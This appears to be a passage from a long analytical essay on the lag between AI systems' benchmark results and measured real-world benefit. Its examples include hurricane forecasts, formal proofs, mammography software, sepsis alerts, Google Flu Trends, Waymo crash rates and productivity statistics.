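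Hurricanes are a harder test because there are few of them and mistakes have serious consequences. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. *Google's new hurricane model was breathtakingly good this season* (Berger, 2025) gives preliminary figures for that year's Atlantic season from Brian McNoldy, a University of Miami researcher. DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the US government's main global model.

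DeepMind's model kept its lead in the following season. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September 2026 the model predicted storm paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and matched them on storm strength, where earlier AI models were weak. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, and that the center ranks it among its best tools.

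The 30% figure is uncertain because early September is only about the middle of a hurricane season, and successive forecasts for one storm tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a handful of storms can decide the average. The center's forecasters could see the model's output, yet their official forecasts were less accurate than the model alone. Doctors with access to GPT-4 also did worse than GPT-4 alone. Hurricane forecasters do have a reason to depart from the model. They avoid changing a forecast abruptly every six hours while towns are deciding whether to evacuate, and a steadier forecast may be more useful even if it is slightly less accurate.

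Still, two consecutive seasons of live results, on storms that formed after the developers built the model, are better evidence of lasting accuracy than nearly any medical AI has. But neither Lowry nor AFP estimates how many deaths were avoided or how many evacuations proved unnecessary, and a better forecast does not save people who ignore it or cannot leave.

### Mathematics

According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day, and the company published both versions on 26 October.

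A proof in Lean starts from a precise statement of the theorem. Each later line must follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, and a small program rejects the proof if any step is wrong. A proof that passes is correct even if the model saw a similar argument in its training data or failed 999 times first, so the faults that make benchmark scores misleading don't apply. Choosing the best of many attempts exaggerates results for drugs and crystals, but for proofs it only uses more computing time.

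A checked proof is therefore itself what mathematicians wanted, whereas a high score on a set of chest X-rays is only a sign that a program may be useful. The lag between the result and external validation shrinks to about a day. The only task left for people is to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture as mathematicians understand it, and for a well-known problem they can do that by reading a few definitions.

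Other mathematicians can use a theorem as soon as it is proven. This result was immediately useful within its field because it implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. A theorem about waves might one day help engineers who work with signals, or it might never help anyone but mathematicians, and no register tracks the uses of theorems outside mathematics. There is also no public count of the problems that AI systems have tried and failed to solve, so we can't calculate a translation rate from the proofs, even for the first stage.

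### What the fast cases have in common

| Prediction | When the answer comes | Who was ready to use it | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | After years of trials | Patients and doctors, after approval | Success in Phase III |
| Crystal | After weeks in a laboratory, if anyone tries | Few people for any one crystal | Use in products |
| Protein structure | When a laboratory solves the same structure | Biologists | Effect on patients |
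| Hurricane track | Within five days | Forecasters | Lives and money saved |
| Proof | Within hours or days | Mathematicians | Use outside mathematics |

Quick feedback matters partly because it produces many test cases. The National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours, so a ten-day storm yields about 40 forecasts and a season yields hundreds. AI drugs had produced ten Phase II results in about eight years. Even if the two technologies were equally good, weather forecasters would find out how well theirs worked long before drug companies did, and they could correct their models in the meantime.

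Checks need to be reliable as well as fast. A-Lab's automatic check was fast but passed known materials as new ones, whereas Lean's check of mathematical proofs is fast and almost never wrong. The X-ray software could improve enough for chemists to trust it, and automated laboratories would then resemble mathematics much more closely than they do now.

AlphaFold and GNoME came from the same company, and much of the difference between them is that AlphaFold had existing users. Biologists already needed the structures of particular proteins and could look them up. Few chemists were waiting for any particular one of GNoME's 381,000 crystals, and someone still has to work out what each could be used for. The hurricane model was even easier to adopt, because people were already making forecasts every six hours and the model's output was the same kind as the one input it replaced.

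AI has done least to reduce the delay from clinical trials, which must wait for patients to get better or worse. That delay cannot be the only obstacle, because new crystals don't face it and still have a weaker record than weather forecasts or protein structures. The delay can also be short. Baricitinib was proven to reduce deaths about two years after software suggested it, because its safety was already known and thousands of patients were already in trials that could test it.

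## Records of systems in everyday use

Hospitals rarely get feedback as quickly as weather forecasters do. Because there are so few randomised trials of medical AI, much of the evidence about it comes from records of ordinary care. These records can cover hundreds of thousands of patients, but they can't show what would have happened to the same patients without the system. Researchers have to compare these patients with others, current or earlier, and can correct only for differences between the groups that somebody recorded.

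### The older mammography software

The longest record of everyday use is for computer-aided detection, an older type of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved the first product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in June 1998. The radiologist read the mammogram as usual, then switched on the marks and looked again at those areas. The FDA (1998) said the device raised the number of cancers radiologists found from about 80 in 100 to almost 88. The approval relied on the manufacturer's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. Later tests on stored images also looked good. In one, described in the Radiological Society of North America's *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004), the software marked 71% of the cancers that two readers had missed.

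Radiologists rarely used computer-aided detection software until insurers paid more for it. In 2001, they used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment in 2002, and by 2008 the software was used for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) put the cost at more than $400 million a year. Medicare was then paying about $7 per examination, and many private insurers paid over $20.

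The first large study of ordinary practice came out in 2007, nine years after approval. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres in three states, seven of which adopted the software during the study. With the software, 32% more women were called back for further tests and 20% more had a biopsy, with no clear effect on early detection, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). Fenton's team estimated that each additional cancer found came with 156 unnecessary recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies.

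This study had a better design than a simple comparison of centres with and without the software. Before the seven centres adopted it, they recalled 10.1% of women, fewer than the 11.2% at the centres that never did. Afterwards they recalled 13.2%. A lasting difference between the two groups can't explain that change. The study's evidence of benefit was weaker. Sensitivity at the seven centres rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had had a mammogram read with the software, so the rise could easily have been chance. The team calculated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to detect a change in sensitivity reliably.

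Lehman and colleagues addressed two other possible objections, that radiologists had still been learning to use the software and that most of the mammograms were on film. They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009 and read by 271 radiologists. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. The results hardly changed when the analysis left out each radiologist's first year with the software.

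The worst result came from the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup, and these radiologists typically used the software for 93% of their examinations, which leaves few without it for comparison. A fall in sensitivity is at least plausible, because in an earlier experiment radiologists were less likely to act on some visible tumours if the software had not marked them. Sánchez describes a newer experiment with the same pattern, in which readers became much less accurate when AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

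To explain why such promising software failed to help, Lehman and colleagues point out that the early studies mostly measured how many cancers it could mark on selected mammograms, where false marks did little harm to the results. In screening, the most optimistic estimate is that the software helps find one extra cancer for every 1,000 women, and to find it the radiologist has to pick out one useful mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

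Neither study was randomised, so radiologists may have used the software more for women whose mammograms were hard to read. That probably explains little of the result in Fenton's study, because six of the seven centres used the software for every screening mammogram once they had it. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a randomised trial with 31,057 women that compared one radiologist using the software with two radiologists without it. The two methods found about the same share of cancers. That result matters in countries where two radiologists read every mammogram, but it doesn't show whether the software helps a radiologist who reads alone, as is usual in the US.

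### AI in German breast screening

The largest study of newer software in ordinary use comes from Germany's national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 460,000 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers worked at Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software.

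Vara's software tags the least suspicious examinations, 57% of the total, as normal. It also raises an alert (the "safety net") when a radiologist has judged an examination normal but the software rates it highly suspicious. The table shows the German results beside Lehman's. The two countries screen different women at different intervals, so the figures are comparable only within each country.

| Per 1,000 examinations | Older software, US: with | Without | Newer AI, Germany: with | Without |
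|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers found | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| In-situ cancers found | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled | 87 | 91 | 37 | 38 |
| Cancers missed and found later | 0.8 | 0.6 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

In Germany, the gain in cancers found with AI was 17.6%, with a plausible range from 5.7% to 30.8%. The researchers had planned a simple comparison, but radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Before they chose, the list of waiting examinations showed which ones the software had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read those in the AI viewer and then switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked features that help with difficult images. The AI group therefore had a larger share of easy cases.

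Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to the kinds of examination that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. Before the correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a gain of about 8%, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. The correction more than doubled the gain in cancers found and made the recall rate slightly lower with AI than without.

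There are good reasons to believe the correction. Easy cases in the AI group would have hidden some of the gain, and some teams used the AI much more than others. Eisemann and colleagues chose the method after testing several on simulated data, and it found almost no effect when they repeated the analysis with a pretend intervention. Still, the result depends on a statistical model in a way that the randomised result from Sweden does not.

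The alerts provide more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their minds 1,077 times, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. There were roughly ten false alerts for each cancer, compared with thousands of false marks for the older software. Two radiologists read every examination in Germany, so the other one might have caught some of these cancers without the alert, and Eisemann and colleagues go too far in saying they would have been missed.

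More than half of the extra cancers were in situ. Invasive cancers increased by 7.8%, with a plausible range that included no increase. The older software had also raised the number of in-situ cancers without finding more invasive ones. In MASAI, which tested a different product, the gain in sensitivity was for invasive cancers. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two or three years of follow-up to learn whether fewer cancers appear between screening rounds.

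### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best if it starts early. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand that used Google's system to detect this damage. Before the system was introduced, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and a result could take up to ten weeks. The system could give a result almost at once, and on stored images it had been about as accurate as specialists.

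In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low. Its designers had deliberately made it strict to avoid wrong answers on blurred or dark images. But only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken properly. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at a hospital, which for some meant a long journey and time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images that looked readable to them.

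Some images took 60 to 90 seconds to upload to the remote server. At one clinic the internet failed for two hours, and staff screened 100 patients that day instead of 200. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because it could mean a trip to the hospital.

The model itself performed well in a later test. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, tested it on more than 7,600 patients in Thai primary care. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91%, against 85% for retina specialists, with about the same specificity. Beede's study had no comparison group and could not measure whether fewer people lost their sight. But it identified problems that no accuracy score would reveal, and a clinic can fix most of them with better lighting, a more tolerant image check or software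 that works offline.

### A sepsis alert and lower mortality

Among hospital alerts, TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, has the most encouraging record. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covers five hospitals where the system monitored 590,736 patients. The analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis for whom the alert had gone off before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. The relative reduction was 18.7%, with a plausible range of 9.4% to 27%.

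This is a large effect on a final outcome, but both groups had the alert. The study compared fast responses with slow ones, so it did not measure the effect of installing TREWS in a hospital. Clinicians also don't respond quickly at random. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have sepsis, of whom 600 have typical signs and a 10% risk of death, and 400 have confusing signs and a 25% risk. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the alerts for patients with typical signs and 40% of the alerts for patients with confusing signs. Even if confirming the alert has no effect on survival, 13.8% of the patients with a quick response will die, against 20% of the others.

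Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were and for their other conditions, which would remove part of such a difference, but not the part due to things clinicians noticed and didn't record. The bias could also go the other way, because staff may respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, which would make the alert look less useful than it is. A real benefit is still quite likely, because earlier antibiotics should help and the small randomised trial described earlier, of a sepsis flag with a pharmacist, also suggests a benefit. But the 18.7% is a poor estimate of what another hospital would gain. Randomising hospitals, or the dates they start using the alert, would give a better one.

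### What happens to doctors' own skill

Using AI can also affect how well people work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

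Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who regularly use the software become less attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. In a letter published under the same title (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest a milder interpretation, that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this safe only if hospitals maintain doctors' unaided skills, for instance by scheduling periods of work with the software off.

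The doctors may not have lost any skill. The centres did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, 1,382 against 795. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, and nobody recorded how long doctors spent on each examination. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but this adjustment couldn't account for hurried work or other differences between the patients.

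Lost skill alone also poorly explains the results with the software on. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. The same device had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial, so with similar patients and unchanged skill the rate should have been about 34%. Instead, it was below the doctors' unaided rate from a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become worse even with the software's help, or the later examinations had fewer adenomas or less time to find them. In their published reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating, which seems right. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change (0.062 before, 0.063 after), so any loss was probably in the growths that matter least.

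If regular use of AI makes doctors worse at working without it, that also weakens some of the randomised evidence. The same doctors in colonoscopy trials often work both with and without AI, so a decline in their unaided work would make the software look better than it is. In the Polish data, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but there was no gain compared with the period before AI was introduced. Records from everyday use tend to show smaller gains than trials. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, an analysis of 17,604 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 29.5% of patients with AI and 27.3% without, a relative gain of 8%, and no gain in advanced adenomas.

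### Google Flu Trends

Systems outside clinics have also failed in use, and the best-known case is a forecasting tool, Google Flu Trends. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the same figure within a day from people's searches. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues compared 50 million common searches with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that together fitted best. On later data they had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

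Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised it. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its later estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

They give two main reasons. One is overfitting. Google had matched 50 million searches to only 1,152 data points, so some searches were bound to fit by chance, or because they also peak in winter. The developers had to remove terms about high-school basketball by hand, which should have warned them that less obvious seasonal terms remained. The other reason is that Google kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches and by showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such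 as a cough. Both changes probably led more people without flu to make the searches that the tool counted.

Lazer and colleagues also compared Flu Trends with a much simpler forecast based on the CDC's own figures from two weeks earlier. The average error was 0.49 percentage points for Flu Trends, 0.31 for the simple forecast and 0.23 for the two combined. The searches were therefore useful, but only as an addition to the CDC data that Google had set out to replace. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

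### Which failures an earlier test would have caught

| Cause | Where it happened | Would external validation have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Far too many false marks on ordinary cases | Older mammography software | Yes, on unselected screening images |
| Inputs that fitted by chance or by season | Google Flu Trends | Yes, on an unusual outbreak |
| Poor images | Thai clinics | Yes, if the test kept every image the clinics took |
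| Slow connections and long journeys | Thai clinics | No |
| Staff misjudging the output, or choosing when to use it | Older mammography software, German screening | No |
| Loss of unaided skill | Polish colonoscopy, possibly | No |
| Changes to the source of the data after launch | Google Flu Trends | No |

The failures in the first three rows come from test data that were too clean or too similar to the training data. Outside tests revealed this problem in Epic's first sepsis model. But test data have to differ from the training data in the respect that matters. Flu Trends passed a test on data its developers had held back, because that winter resembled the ones before it. A test that discards unreadable photographs, as many do, would also have missed the main problem in Thailand.

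A silent trial in the clinic would have revealed the slow uploads, since it uses the clinic's own cameras and network. It would not have shown how radiologists cope with thousands of false marks, or which examinations they choose to read with AI. Those effects appear only when people act on the output, and a randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure them.

Loss of skill and changes in the data can take months or years to appear, so even a good trial may end too early to detect them. The Polish centres' arrangement suggests an inexpensive way to keep checking for them. A hospital that switches its software off on randomly chosen days has a control group for as long as it uses the software. It would also need good records from before the software arrived, because if doctors' unaided skills fade, the days without AI become a worse comparison every year.

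## How long each step has taken

The older mammography software was on sale for nine years before the first large study of its effects came out. Google's eye-screening system took six years to get from a strong score on stored photographs to a published accuracy test in Thai primary care. Both waits are shorter than the 17 years usually quoted for medical research in general to reach patients.

### Where the 17 years comes from

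The 17-year figure comes mainly from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, a short review by two University of Missouri researchers (Balas and Boren, 2000). They looked at nine procedures that a landmark trial had supported, such as flu vaccination (1968) and mammography (1982). For each one, they divided the share of eligible patients getting it years later by the number of years since the trial. Use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace a procedure takes 15.6 years to go from no patients to half of them. Adding about a year for researchers to submit the original paper and for a journal to accept it brings the total to roughly 17.

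The 17 years therefore runs from the end of a study to the point when half of eligible patients get the treatment. The invented lung program had its trial results in 2023, so on this measure it would reach half of eligible patients in 2040, 22 years after its benchmark paper. The 17 years excludes the time between a promising idea and a successful trial, a stage most medical AI has not yet completed.

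The procedures behind the average also spread at very different rates. Cholesterol screening reached 65% of people 11 years after its 1984 trial, a pace that would pass 50% in under nine years. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks reached only 20% in 18 years, and at that pace would take 45 years to reach 50%. Balas and Boren averaged the nine rates, which gives the fast procedures most of the influence. Calculating the time to 50% for each procedure and averaging those times gives about 20 years from the same data.

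*Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential American report on health care, repeated the estimate as "about 15 to 20 years", and the number spread from there. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research. Three studies gave a figure of 17 years, but each timed something different. Balas and Boren timed the route from original research to use. A second study traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers, which spanned 13 to 21 years. The third gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to sale.

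Morris and colleagues suspect that studies agree on about 17 years partly because citation indexes and people's memories don't go back much further. They also found that Balas and Boren had used the bottom of a 6-to-13-year range for one step. Using the whole range makes the total 17 to 23 years. Only one of the studies they reviewed measured the time until use in practice, which is what the 17 years is supposed to describe.

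Treatments and tools sometimes come into use before there is evidence that they work, so a short lag to use is good only if they do. Morris and colleagues give the example of lidocaine, which doctors widely gave to heart-attack patients as a preventive treatment for 25 years without any evidence that it worked. The older mammography software and the chatbots that patients already consult also came into use before there was evidence that they worked.

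### Cases that have not finished

People tend to leave out systems that are not yet in use when they calculate the average lag, because those systems have no lag to measure. The average therefore covers only the quicker systems.

Suppose five tools each have a strong benchmark result. Three reached routine use after 2, 4 and 7 years, and the other two have been waiting for 3 and 8 years. The three in routine use have an average lag of 4.3 years and a median of 4. The average for all five must be higher, since one of the other two has already waited 8 years.

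The standard correction, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each tool not yet in use for as long as it has been observed. Each time a tool enters use, the method calculates what fraction of the tools still waiting that tool represents.

| Year | Tools still in the count | What happens | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | One enters use | 80% |
| 3 | 4 | One drops out, because its record ends here | 80% |
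| 4 | 3 | One enters use | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 7 | 2 | One enters use | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
| 8 | 1 | The last record ends | 27% |

The share still waiting first falls below half in year 7, so the corrected median is 7 years instead of 4.

The method assumes that a tool whose record ends early has the same prospects as the others, which is wrong if its makers gave up. If the builders of the three-year tool had gone bankrupt, the right estimate for the share in use by year 7 would be 60%, not 73%. Developers abandon many AI systems, and outsiders often can't tell whether a project has been abandoned or is just slow.

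One review that Morris and colleagues cite found that clinical trials with null or negative results took six to eight years to be published, compared with four to five years for trials with positive results. Averaging only the trials published so far therefore underestimates the lag.

### Dates for eight kinds of system

The table below gives dates for eight kinds of AI system. "Routine use" means the first regular service anywhere, which can come many years before most people have access.

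| System | First strong test result | First routine use | First measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque reading | 1989, on handwritten postcodes | 1996, in American banks | No well-known public figure |
| Older mammography software | 1998, in the maker's studies | About 2002, once Medicare paid more | None |
| Newer mammography AI | 2019, on stored images | 2021, in Germany | 2023, less reading for radiologists |
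| Eye screening | 2016, on stored photographs | 2018, in American clinics | 2023, more patients seen per hour |
| AI weather models | 2022, on past weather | 2025, at ECMWF | 2025, smaller errors in hurricane tracks |
| AI-discovered drugs | 2019, in mice | None by November 2026 | None for a new drug |
| Coding assistants | 2021, on short programming problems | 2022 | 2023, on one small laboratory task |
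| Driverless cars | 2005, in a desert race | 2020, in Phoenix | 2024, fewer injury crashes |

The dates depend on judgement, and another author might move several by a year or two. Each row follows a kind of system rather than a single product. The eye-screening row, for example, starts with Google's result and continues with a different company's device. Rows that combine products this way look faster than the history of any one product would.

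Cheque reading is the oldest success in the table, and it had an unusually clear target. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) explains that banks considered a machine worth buying once it could read half of all cheques with under 1% errors and pass the rest to a person. The neural network had to identify the cheques it was unsure of, but it did not need to outperform the clerks, who were already there to read the ones it rejected. The first machines still took seven years to reach banks after the result on postcodes.

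Seven of the eight systems reached routine use, with a median lag of three years from the first strong result. Four of those seven had their first strong result since 2016 and took one to three years, whereas cheque reading took seven and driverless cars took 15. Lags may well have shortened for software, but the recent systems were bound to look fast, because one with its first strong result in 2022 can count as finished in 2026 only if it took four years or less. The Kaplan–Meier correction for unfinished systems barely changes the median, because only one of the eight is unfinished. That number is low because people remember the systems that reached routine use. Hundreds of intensive-care models were never put into use, and each would add a row with no date for routine use.

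### Driverless cars

The US military's research agency, DARPA, held the first race for driverless vehicles on 13 March 2004. According to DARPA (2014), 15 vehicles set off from Barstow, California, on a 142-mile desert course for a prize of $1 million. None finished, and the best travelled 7.5 miles. In the autumn of 2005, 195 teams entered a second race, and five vehicles completed its 132 miles. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. The 2007 race took place in a mock city with other traffic, where the vehicles had to obey California's driving rules. Six of the 11 teams finished, and a team led by Carnegie Mellon University won.

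Google started its self-driving project in 2009. Nextgov's *Google's biggest innovation, according to Google, is its robot cars* (2012) reports that co-founder Sergey Brin predicted in 2012 that everyone would have access to robot cars within five years. Chris Urmson, who ran the project, suggested to Fortune (2015) that people could buy one in about four years. Most car executives at the time thought a commercial driverless car was at least a decade away, and their forecast was more accurate.

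Progress on the road was gradual. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a small car with a top speed of 25 mph. The project, by then named Waymo, began carrying volunteers around Phoenix in larger cars in 2017. From about 2019 some of them paid for rides with nobody at the wheel, but they had signed non-disclosure agreements, and such trips made up only 5–10% of rides in 2020. On 8 October 2020, Waymo (2020) announced that it was opening the driverless service to the public, 15 years after the desert race and 13 after the mock city.

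Growth then took several more years. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which suggests that at this rate the company might reach a million a week by early 2026. NetChoice, a technology trade group, put the figure at a little over 500,000 in mid-2026. The public service reached 14 cities that September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

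Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to show that Waymo's growth has slowed in California, its largest market. Riders there took about 357,000 trips a week in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than at the April peak. Between July and September, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles in the state without a rider.

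The safety record is the strongest evidence of benefit for any system in the table. Three comparisons, at very different mileages, agree closely.

| Who made the comparison | Driverless miles | Injury crashes, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's researchers, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026 | About 50 million | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer |

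*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes the earliest of these, along with a study of insurance claims that also found large reductions. A peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo now updates the figures on its own website, and its latest release reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. That is about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for average drivers over the same distance.

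Waymo's own comparison with human drivers calls for some caution. Police records miss many minor human crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. This adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. The figures cover city streets, not freeways. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, which is reasonable but relies on a statistical model. The human average includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the comparison doesn't establish that the car is safer than a careful driver.

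The independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same cities. The result varied by city, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies do not publish their mileage.

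Crash rates can also leave out unusual failures. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped or slowed for a school bus with flashing lights and then driven past it. The US road-safety regulator is now investigating whether the fix worked, since most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo issued another recall after cars drove past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo also stayed off freeways for more than two months in 2026, until the end of July.

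Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to tell us much about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's whole driverless distance. The national benefit is also still tiny, because that distance is less than 0.01% of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

### The whole economy

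In the latest Census Bureau figures, 25.0% of American establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). In computing and publishing, more than 60% use it. Current use is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. Comparisons further back are difficult because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function.

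Use of AI has spread faster than profit from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same as before. McKinsey and the Census Bureau survey different companies, so the 37% is not a share of the 25%. A company can also answer yes if AI raised its profit by only a fraction of a per cent.

National statistics show little benefit so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s.

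AI could be producing gains worth hundreds of billions of dollars that are too small to see in this statistic. Suppose AI saves 2% of working time in the establishments that use it, and that these employ half of all workers because larger firms adopt sooner. Output per hour would then rise by about 1%. Spread over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which is smaller than the usual year-to-year variation.

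Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a major new technology should make measured productivity worse before it gets better. To use the technology well, firms have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and invent new products. This work uses labour, but statisticians mostly don't count its results as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 people who each produce one unit a week. In the first year ten of them stop production to reorganise the work around AI, so measured output falls to 90 and productivity appears to drop by 10%. In the second year all 100 are producing again, each now making 1.15 units a week, and productivity appears to jump by 28%. Both changes are overstated because the accounts leave out the value of the reorganisation, which the firm built in the first year and used in the second. Plotted over time, measured productivity forms a J-shaped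 curve. For computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting these hidden investments would put American productivity in 2017 at a level 15.9% above the official measure.

Weak productivity growth early on is consistent with both the J-curve and the hypothesis that AI will never pay off, so it supports neither over the other. Firms that adopted AI first would provide better evidence, since their productivity should be rising by now if the J-curve applies. McKinsey's figure stayed at 37%, which is mild evidence against the theory, though a year is a short time. The spending that the J-curve predicts is certainly under way. Lichtenberg puts American investment in AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP, and judges that AI so far looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution.

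The electric motor is the classic precedent. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the first central power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories at the end of the 1890s. Their share passed half only around 1920, and the big gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

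Factories were slow to electrify partly because of the price of electricity and partly because of how they were built. A steam engine turned one long overhead shaft, and belts ran from it to every machine, so owners built tall, cramped buildings around the shaft. At first many of them replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shaft, which saved some fuel. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put everything on one floor in the order the work needed, and shut down one machine without stopping the rest. But the new layout required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money.

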